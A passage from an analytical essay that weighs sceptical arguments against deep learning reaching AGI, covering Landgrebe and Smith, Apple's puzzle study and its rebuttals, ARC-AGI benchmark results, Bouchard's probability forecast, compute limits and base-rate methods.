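Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. Naming the ability doesn't explain how the brain does it or why a computer can't. People have probably also had some preparation. Evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years, and most situations that seem new are largely made of familiar parts. Someone who has only ever driven on the right can manage on her first day in Britain, because almost everything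 else about driving is the same.

People also cope less well than the argument suggests. Simon asks whether individuals cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes at all. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the storm, people can't do it, so AGI doesn't need to either. If it means getting by with rough approximations, computers can make those too, and computer models are the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss this as a reply to an argument they never made, and say that people have evolved to handle the great variety of situations they meet. That is surely true, but it doesn't answer Simon's question about computers.

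In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith gave a fuller explanation, arguing that people interpret what others say in the light of their own intentions, their bodies and a lifetime of experience, all of which machines lack. This might be a serious obstacle to deep learning, but it is a claim about psychology. They allowed that an entity without human biology could evolve to hold convincing conversations if it had real intentions and the capacity to change as our ancestors did over some three million years. They relied on the mathematics to rule out computers.

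### What would refute the argument

Landgrebe and Smith devote much of their 2026 paper to flaws in the tests that AI companies use, including the leaking of test questions into training data. Unlike many less careful sceptics, they rightly say it would be a mistake to conclude that this evidence "vindicates our impossibility thesis". They write that their thesis is universal (no machine will ever achieve AGI), whereas the failure of a test shows only that something is wrong with that test.

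A claim that no machine will ever do something should be easy to refute with one machine that does it, provided everyone agrees on what would count. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith came close to saying. They listed four conditions that would together be "strong evidence" of AGI:

- The machine can hold convincing conversations of any length, without the human having to make special allowances for it.
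- It takes part as a person would, instead of only reacting to what the human says.
- The conversation is spoken.
- The machine can see the other person and respond to gestures and facial expressions.

They thought that no machine could do this, and that most people would quickly notice something wrong with a machine they were talking to. The evidence so far is against the second prediction. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people hold five-minute conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then say which was the human. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real human. They picked GPT-4o, an older model used as a baseline, 21% of the time.

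This result doesn't meet the four conditions, because the test lasted only five minutes and didn't require the machine to see anyone. But the machines that Landgrebe and Smith reviewed in 2019 were so poor that the two expected any user to spot them immediately. They cited GPT-2's score of 4.1% on a set of factual questions, including one about which US state has the largest land area. Within six years, a much larger model of the same general type was passing for human with strangers. Landgrebe and Smith had attributed the earlier failures to limits that no amount of data or computing power could overcome, so the improvement counts against their explanation, but it doesn't refute their conclusion.

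Landgrebe and Smith's latest prediction is that machines will fail on tests that are hard to prepare for and use constantly renewed material, because machines can't cope with sequences of text that weren't in their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. Almost every long message sent to a chatbot is a sequence nobody has written before, and chatbots usually give a sensible answer. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that models make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to prevent leaks. They presumably mean that machines will fail when the material is new in some deeper way, but they don't say how to measure that or what score would change their minds.

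The fairest test of Landgrebe and Smith's thesis would combine their two proposals. A machine that met the 2019 conditions for months and kept up with people on new problems would be an AGI by the definition in their book. But no finite test can cover conversations of every length, and a determined sceptic can always suspect that a new problem resembled something in the training data. To make their thesis properly testable, Landgrebe and Smith would have to say in advance how long the conversations and how new the problems must be.

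## Reasoning tests that models failed

Critics of deep learning cite failed tests more often than theorems. A model may fail a reasoning test because of a flaw in the test, a limitation of that particular model, or a training method that wouldn't produce the missing ability at any scale. It may also fail because no training method could produce that ability in a deep network. Only this last explanation would help rule out deep learning, and the test score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

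Models would fail some reasoning tests even if deep learning does lead to general intelligence, because every model before the first AGI will fail something that people can do. Like the absence of AGI so far, a failure is strong evidence against deep learning only if a route that leads to AGI should have succeeded by now. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence, but a failure that persists through years of larger models and new training methods is much stronger evidence.

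### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that engineers have trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The six researchers, who worked at Apple, chose puzzles that they could make harder in small steps, and used a simulator to check every move:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
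- **Checker Jumping:** Swap *n* red checkers with *n* blue ones along a line that has one empty space. This takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Get *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

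The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and each had 25 attempts at every size of puzzle. Ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model's accuracy fell to roughly zero on the hardest. This happened at about eight disks in Tower of Hanoi (255 moves), four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). As the puzzles approached these sizes, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limits.

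When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models only had to follow it, yet they failed at about the same number of disks as they had without it. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning. Marcus wrote about the results in *The Guardian* under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do".

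### Which failures survived the corrections

Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, that a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across the river under the puzzle's rules. The models had therefore scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and that three pairs can cross.

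Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of space for their answers. Each move takes about 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit of 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,600. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models stopped before they had to. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This explanation doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues recorded, because with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

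Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To save space, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

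When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini only on solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. Its hardest case was five pairs in a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The failure at three pairs was a weakness of particular models, since another LLM of the same period didn't share it.

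### Why the algorithm didn't help

The models had probably already learned the Tower of Hanoi algorithm. When Lawsen prompted several of them for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials to be sure of the rate. Putting the algorithm in the prompt could hardly help if the models' difficulty was in carrying it out.

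Shojaee and colleagues tried to answer this by also supplying an algorithm for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement. But that algorithm is a search that tries each legal move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck, so the models still had to find the right moves themselves.

Nor were the Tower of Hanoi errors just occasional slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If its success rate was 95% and its chance of a slip was the same on every move, it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle with probability

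0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66

Shojaee and colleagues had found a real weakness. The model's actual success rate was close to zero, so each move must have become harder as the puzzle grew.

It is unclear whether general intelligence requires the ability to recite a long Tower of Hanoi solution. Few people could recite the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake, and a person who wanted the answer would use real disks, paper or a computer. Shojaee and colleagues didn't let the models run programs, for the same reason that a mathematics teacher might ban software from an exam on integration. The restriction makes sense if the aim is to measure unaided reasoning, but an AGI could use whatever tools people use.

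LLMs can also carry out long sequences reliably when they handle each step as a separate small task and several copies of a model vote on the answer. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this method to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without any mistakes. If each copy is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, one copy working alone would get through 255 moves without an error only 8% of the time, but a majority of 11 copies would be wrong only about once in two billion moves. The designers gave the models the strategy, so the result shows that LLMs can carry out a long plan, which the earlier models had failed to do, but not that they can devise one.

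### Chollet's case against scaling

The ARC-AGI tests are a better source of evidence because researchers have followed the scores for years. François Chollet created the first version in 2019. In a typical task, the test-taker sees three or four pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that changes the left grid in each pair into the right one, and applies it to a new grid. For example, each left grid might contain a few green outlines, some closed and some with gaps, and each right grid might show the same outlines with the inside of every closed one coloured yellow. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

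Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough training data. He thought a better measure was how efficiently a system learns a new skill from little experience. In his view, an LLM stores a vast number of patterns and applies the ones that fit, and a larger model stores more of them but is hardly better at working out a rule it has never seen. He therefore expected scaling alone to fail, and favoured combining deep learning with a search through possible programs.

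For about four years, scores on ARC supported Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only about 5% in 2024. Critics should look for failures like this one, which persisted through a great deal of scaling. In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a contest, the ARC Prize, to test whether AGI needs new ideas. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the contest's best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

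Chollet called o3 a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also said it wasn't AGI, and that putting more computation into GPT-4 could not have produced the same result. He had correctly identified a limit of one training method. Engineers got past it by using reinforcement learning to train an LLM to reason, which is still deep learning.

### From near zero to near perfect

ARC Prize then released two harder versions. The table compares AI systems' early and later scores on each version. The early scores are from 2020 for the first version and from soon after release for the other two.

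| Version | People | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 64% on average | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 60% on average | 0% for LLMs without reasoning training, a few per cent for the best reasoning models | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 100%, by definition | 0.51% (best model, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

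ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the first version but harder rules. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at about 20 cents per task, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The following March, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, reported that LLMs scored below 20%. Since the same models scored over 90% on many tests of knowledge, the survey concluded that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal challenges". Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December four teams had passed 85% on hidden tasks without internet access.

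ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple games. The player isn't given instructions or told the goal, so it has to experiment. To score 100%, an AI must finish every level in no more moves than the median for people who completed that level. ARC Prize determined these medians by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply during 2026, after early results that seemed to support the critics strongly. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The best verified score had reached only 7.78% by July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own memory features. Faisal reports that by December Claude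 Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

The model was the same, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the test conditions. The standard software keeps only the notes a model writes, while OpenAI's features also preserve its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard conditions, but Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize still thinks an AGI should manage with the standard software, which is reasonable, but some of the early failures were clearly failures of memory rather than reasoning.

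Low scores on a new version are also weak evidence because of how designers choose the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI" by design. If designers pick tasks that current models fail, the models' first scores will be low whatever the prospects of deep learning. It still matters that designers can find such tasks, and how long the tasks stay hard. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months.

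The high scores should also be read with caution. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, warns that developers can train models on material aimed at a particular test. Hidden tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on thousands of similar puzzles. If AI companies have to train models this way for every new kind of puzzle, Chollet's complaint that skill can be bought with training data still applies.

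People are also still cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. It estimated that the energy a player's brain used in a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents as electricity. Cost matters here because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can".

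### Were the successful systems just scaled-up LLMs?

The systems that scored well on these tests were mostly LLMs with added components. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open LLM that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. For ARC-AGI-2's grid tasks, several copies of the model write programs that might produce the right grids, test them, and revise the answers. For ARC-AGI-3's games, the model tries short sequences of moves and saves confirmed rules to files. Its parameters don't change during play, so it learns each game only from those files and what it has just seen. Frieder credits the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

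Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement from existing models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. The models scored about 99% on the public games, with no change to their parameters. A few months earlier, someone could easily have mistaken those models' failures for a limit of the networks themselves.

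Other results depended little on scale. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, far above GPT-4o's 5%, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Methods without a neural network have done worse so far. Case and Danger's symbolic program scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it scored 31.53% in the contest.

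These results support Chollet's doubts about scaling alone, since the best systems also relied on training in reasoning, better memory or the ability to write and run code. But they don't support ruling out deep learning. In the systems that Frieder and Zeng and colleagues describe, a trained network generates the rules, writes the programs and selects what to try next. These systems could be called hybrids, as Marcus calls them, but the network would still be a large part of the route.

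### Which predictions could have failed

Chollet's prediction that ordinary LLMs would not pass ARC-AGI-1 simply by getting larger was precise enough to test. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, without special training in reasoning. It scored only about 10%, so he was right about that kind of model, at least up to that size.

Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made another testable prediction, that AIs would need many more moves than people even in games they finished. This one was false, as GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed and called the result a "material milestone". It also repeated its statement from the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real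 world often lacks.

The claim that AGI needs "new ideas" is much harder to test. In December 2025, Knoop put AI reasoning systems on a par with the invention of LLMs but said that AGI still needed new ideas (ARC Prize, 2025). No result could refute that claim if every advance that works counts as a new idea. Enthusiasts can likewise make their view impossible to refute by counting every advance as more scaling.

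*The Illusion of Thinking* also described its "fundamental barriers" too vaguely to test. Shojaee and colleagues could have predicted, for instance, that no LLM of any size, however it was trained, would ever write out a correct solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without tools. A single success would refute that prediction. But even if the prediction held, it would count against deep learning as a route to general intelligence only if general intelligence required being able to do this.

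Chollet has proposed a more useful standard, which is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. Low first scores would again be weak evidence against deep learning, but low scores after several years of new training methods would be much stronger evidence.

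## Slow learning, physical limits and a probability below one in a thousand

Critics who cite failed tests seldom give a probability, but some critics do. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on an effective altruism forum, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at "significantly less than" 1 in 1,000. Three weeks later, Bouchard lowered the estimate to well under 1 in 5,000 and extended the period to the end of 2034. Readers can use probabilities this low to calculate how sure Bouchard has to be of each premise.

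### Five reasons to doubt scaling

Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, that current AI learns very slowly, and that scaling won't close the gap, for five reasons:

1. Continuing to scale up reinforcement learning would take more electricity than the world generates.
2. AI models can't learn from video in the way LLMs learn from text, and an AGI would need to see.
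3. Many skills have left almost no data to learn from. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for instance, and business negotiations happen behind closed doors.
4. Most jobs keep changing, so a worker has to adapt quickly from a few examples.
5. Even where data are plentiful and the task stays the same, LLMs generalise badly. Bouchard wrote that none had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic or technical field.

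These reasons overlap. Human therapists also train without thousands of recordings, so the lack of data is a problem only for a slow learner. The same is true of the need to adapt. A system that learned as efficiently as people do would overcome both problems and wouldn't need so much electricity. The second reason assumes that an AGI must be able to see, which is doubtful, since people blind from birth have general intelligence.

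Bouchard also argues against something narrower than deep learning. In the post, Bouchard allows that new fundamental ideas within deep learning "could one day change that", and in the comments expects any eventual AGI to run on some kind of neural network. But the forecast covers AGI by any method. Reasons to think scaling will fail can't support that forecast unless Bouchard also has a reason to think nobody will find the new ideas by 2032.

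### How much faster people learn

The post's main example is AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games and then, by Bouchard's figure, played against itself for 60,000 years. Bouchard compares this with a hypothetical person who turns professional at 35 after playing for 16 hours a day since birth. That person would have practiced for 35 × 16/24 ≈ 23 years. Since 60,000/23 ≈ 2,600, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

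The arithmetic is right, and the assumptions about the human deliberately keep the ratio low. Someone who practised for 10,000 hours would have played for only 1.1 years, which would raise the ratio to over 50,000. The figure of 60,000 years is less certain. DeepMind trained AlphaStar as a league of many agents that played one another, and said that each agent in an early version had played for up to 200 years. If 60,000 years is the total for the whole league, a single agent may have practised only about nine times as long as Bouchard's imaginary human.

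People clearly learn StarCraft from less practice on either count. But a person comes to the game with a brain shaped by evolution and years of other experience, while AlphaStar began with random parameters. A fairer comparison would give a new game to a network that has already learned a lot. ARC-AGI-3 does this, and GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than the typical person. Bouchard had dismissed nearly all benchmarks as evidence about AGI, "with perhaps the sole exception of the ARC-AGI benchmarks". The result shows that the factor of 2,500 isn't a fixed property of deep learning, although ARC-AGI-3's games are much simpler than StarCraft, so it doesn't prove that networks generally learn as efficiently as people.

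A machine can also make up for slow learning by practicing more if it has a simulator. DeepMind fitted all those years of StarCraft into a few weeks by running many games at once. But nobody has a comparable simulator for psychotherapy or most other jobs.

Bouchard's stronger point is that AlphaStar stopped learning once its training ended. Some leading players suspected that its win rate levelled off because each region's top league had only about 200 players, who faced it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses. Sutton also criticizes LLMs for not learning after training, though he thinks deep learning can fix this.

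### Five years of the world's electricity

Bouchard took the electricity figure from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared giving a reasoning model more reinforcement learning during training with letting it think for longer before it answers. In OpenAI's charts for a mathematics test, 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

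Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning would be needed for an improvement as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had achieved that improvement with about 100 times as much initial training, which earlier research suggested was equivalent to about 1,000 times as much thinking. Doubling the number of factors of ten, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. xAI had trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, with reinforcement learning already taking about half of the computation. A millionfold increase would therefore require about a million data centres of that size and five years of the world's electricity.

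These numbers are about right. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so a millionth of five years' supply is 0.15 terawatt-hours. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, 200,000 chips use that much in a month, which is a plausible length for a training run.

Bouchard reports both figures correctly but wrongly adds that users might not notice the improvement. Ord's figures are for an improvement that most users noticed immediately. In the comments, Bouchard also treats the calculation as evidence that rapid progress to AGI is close to physically impossible. David Mathers, a commenter with a doctorate in philosophy, pointed out that nobody has worked out how much computation AGI needs. Without that number, no one can tell whether AGI needs more computation than the limit allows.

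Ord's estimate also covers only one way of improving models, with the methods of 2025, and relies on a few charts from a single company. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of his analysis, but argues that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

Ord himself is much less certain than Bouchard. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says AGI "could easily be more than a decade away", but he doesn't rule out much faster progress. His essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, argues that when experts keep disagreeing, we should spread our credence over a wide range of dates.

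### Refusing to follow other forecasters

Bouchard's own best guess for 2032 was below 1 in 10,000. According to the post, the only reason to give a higher number was "a desire to herd toward the predictions of other people", which Bouchard considers a bad practice. Bouchard also distrusts many people who expect AGI soon, because some of them don't know that most experts disagree with them.

Bouchard relays an account of people in one community sitting in a circle and telling each other ever earlier dates for AGI, each reacting to the last. Such opinions deserve little extra weight because, like those of a guru's followers, they aren't independent. Other people's judgements are still part of the evidence about what will happen in 2032. Bouchard compares the exercise to debating each other's probabilities that there is peanut butter in the cupboard when someone could go and look, but in this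 case nobody can look yet.

Bouchard also declined to move the forecast towards those of experts and superforecasters, but noted that their median date for AGI was after 2045, which made the forecast look less like an outlier. The late median doesn't help much, because it is compatible with a substantial chance of an early arrival. The experts on the LEAP panel gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039. If the chance is the same every year, that implies about 10% by the end of 2032, a hundred times Bouchard's upper limit.

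Mathers is also a sceptic, and thought AGI was probably about 25 years away. Mathers was one of LEAP's superforecasters and recalled giving perhaps 2% or 3% to the panel's scenario of rapid progress by 2030. Bouchard thought that scenario was less likely than John F. Kennedy having survived his assassination and still being alive at 108. Mathers replied that a forecaster who learns that experts are several orders of magnitude more confident should adjust their estimate at least a little.

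Bouchard acknowledges that waiting won't settle this argument. If there has been no rapid progress by the start of 2031, Bouchard's forecast will have given that outcome a probability of 0.9999 and Mathers's 0.975, a ratio of only about 1.03. The premises behind the forecasts are easier to check.

### The missing new idea

One of those premises has already failed. Bouchard wrote that no LLM had ever had a correct and novel idea, and doubted that even a million times more data and computation would be enough to produce one. Mathers responded with an objection that Claude had raised to an unpublished philosophical argument, and was fairly sure the objection was new. Bouchard wasn't persuaded, and a single philosophical objection is hard to verify. But within about a year, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

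To see how far this should move the forecast, suppose that in November 2025 Bouchard was 98% sure of a view on which AGI by 2032 is impossible, and gave the other 2% to a rival view on which it has a 5% chance. The overall forecast was then

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%

If the mathematical results were ten times more likely on the rival view, its odds would rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a credence of about 17%, and the forecast would rise to about 0.8%. If they were 200 times more likely, the credence would be 80% and the forecast 4%. These inputs are invented, but the pattern is general. Almost all of a tiny probability comes from the chance that the forecaster's view is wrong, so one very surprising result can multiply it many times.

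Bouchard could reply that mathematics is a special case, because computers can check the answers, and that new ideas in biology or economics are harder. That is a reason to choose a factor nearer 10 than 200, but the forecast should still change. Bouchard counted the absence of new ideas as evidence against AGI, so their appearance has to count in its favour.

### Will the hardware run out?

The electricity argument assumes that chips and training methods stay roughly as they are. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that neither has much room left to improve. He starts from the fact that a chip has to bring data together and do arithmetic on them. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient, but the data still have to travel. Larger memories are slower because they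 lie further from the part of the chip that does the calculating. Engineers could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic power, he says, but they couldn't supply it with data fast enough to use that power.

In his view, the graphics chips that run nearly all deep learning stopped improving much in value for money in about 2018. Since then, designers have found improvements that can be made only once, such as storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Each equal step of progress in AI takes several times the resources of the step before, and better chips used to supply most of that increase. Because they no longer could, he expected "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

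Dettmers may be right about chips without being right about AGI. He defines AGI as including physical work, so a machine that did every desk job wouldn't count. He also thinks human brains have reached a physical limit, because a mother couldn't eat enough to support a baby with a larger one. But that would still put human-level intelligence within the limits of physics. A brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a single modern AI chip. The brain may be organised in a way that chips can't copy, but that would be a limit on the chips we now build, whereas Dettmers claims in his title that AGI will not happen at all.

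Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and Together AI, published a reply a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that today's models lag behind the hardware because developers trained them on older chips. Raising 20% to 100% would be a useful fivefold gain, but far smaller than Ord's factor of a million. The 20% figure also fits Dettmers's account, in which much of a chip sits idle waiting for data. The two disagree about how much of that idle time better software can recover. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could already help write the specialised programs that control these chips.

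A year later, companies are still building data centres. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI hardware industry, expected them to add 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. At a kilowatt per chip, that is enough for about 250 copies of the data centre that trained Grok 4. This is far short of a million copies, so Ord and Dettmers are right that nobody can reach AGI by scaling up reinforcement learning indefinitely.

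Recent progress has depended less on hardware than either side suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years, though computation is still "perhaps the most important resource" for research. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR examined the error OpenAI's models make in predicting unseen text after their initial training. That error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

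Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient every year. If that continued, and if it applied to reinforcement learning, developers would get the equivalent of Ord's millionfold increase in

ln(1,000,000) / ln(6) ≈ 7.7 years

without a single extra chip. Both conditions are uncertain, and a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might not produce AGI. Still, an increase that looks physically impossible at a fixed level of efficiency could take less than a decade if efficiency keeps improving.

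Dettmers had allowed for something like this in his essay, which says that a small company that managed to "innovate beyond scale" might build the best model. In a later post on his blog, *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes doing this himself on a small scale. He changed the software around a small model, for instance to correct function names the model had copied wrongly, and raised its score on a bug-fixing test from 0% to 24%, about the level of the much larger GPT-4o. The transformer may be "close to physically optimal", as he claims, in how efficiently it moves data around a chip, but that doesn't limit what researchers can gain from better training.

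### Testing Lindy's law

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander used Lindy's law to argue that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, as sceptics claim, one might still come soon. The law assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one advance and the next. If *t* years have passed since the last advance, the next is at least *s* years away when we are at most *t*/(*t* + *s*) of the way through the gap. The probability of that is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the probability that the next advance comes within *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*).

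Six years remain until the end of 2032. The chance of another advance as big as the transformer, which is nine years old, in that time is 6/(9 + 6) = 40%. For one as big as modern deep learning, which is sixteen years old, it is 6/(16 + 6) ≈ 27%. For the chance to be 0.1%, *t*, the time since the last comparable advance, would have to be about 6,000 years.

Alexander's own list of landmarks, which dates the first multi-layer networks to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010, offers a rough test of the law. Someone applying it in 1983, after sixteen years, would have expected an even chance of the next big step by 1999. The step came in 2010, and under the law a wait at least that long had a 37% chance. This shows how imprecise the law's predictions are, though it isn't a serious failure. The list also contains only steps that led to LLMs, which Alexander could identify only in hindsight.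 And people tend to ask about the next paradigm during a boom, so the present may not be a random moment.

A bigger problem is that a new paradigm may not be enough for AGI. If one in ten advances as big as the transformer would lead to AGI before the deadline, the 40% chance falls to 4%. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a companion to Bouchard's post, lists six missing abilities: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If each needed its own transformer-sized advance, and the six were independent, the chance of getting them all by the end of 2032 would be 0.4^6, or about 0.4%. That is the best case for Bouchard under Lindy's law, and it is still four times the one-in-a-thousand threshold.

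Alexander also expects little delay after the discovery. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He thinks AI companies have little reason to look for alternatives while scaling still works, and that if it stops working, they will quickly try the proposals they already have. This is plausible for an idea that runs well on existing chips. A method that needed different hardware, or experience collected slowly in the physical world, could take much longer.

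### A starting probability from 1956

Lindy's law needs an earlier success to count from, and nobody has built an AGI before. Tom Davidson, who studies when advanced AI might arrive, proposed a method for such cases. In *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he treats each year of AI research since 1956 as one attempt, and asks how likely the first attempt was to succeed. Every failure then lowers the chance for the following year. If the first attempt had a chance of 1/*m*, his figures fit the rule that after *n* failures the chance of success in the next *s* years is

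*s* / (*m* − 1 + *n* + *s*)

This is the formula from Lindy's law with *m* − 1 extra years of failure added at the start.

To choose *m*, Davidson looked at ambitious research that had succeeded. For example, nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in a powered aeroplane before 1900, and people landed on the moon in 1969. His examples took 78 years on average, which suggests a first-year chance between 1/100 and 1/50. But he had picked successes, and AGI may be harder than any of them, so his conservative estimate is 1/300. He recommends staying above 1/3,000, and probably above 1/1,000, because anything lower gives a serious scientific field almost no chance of reaching one of its central goals within a century.

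The right-hand column of the table applies the formula to Bouchard's forecast, with 70 failed years up to 2025 and seven years to go.

| Chance in the first year | AGI within 100 years of starting | AGI in 2026–2032, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 0.65% |
| 1/3,000 | 3.2% | 0.23% |
| 1/6,900 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

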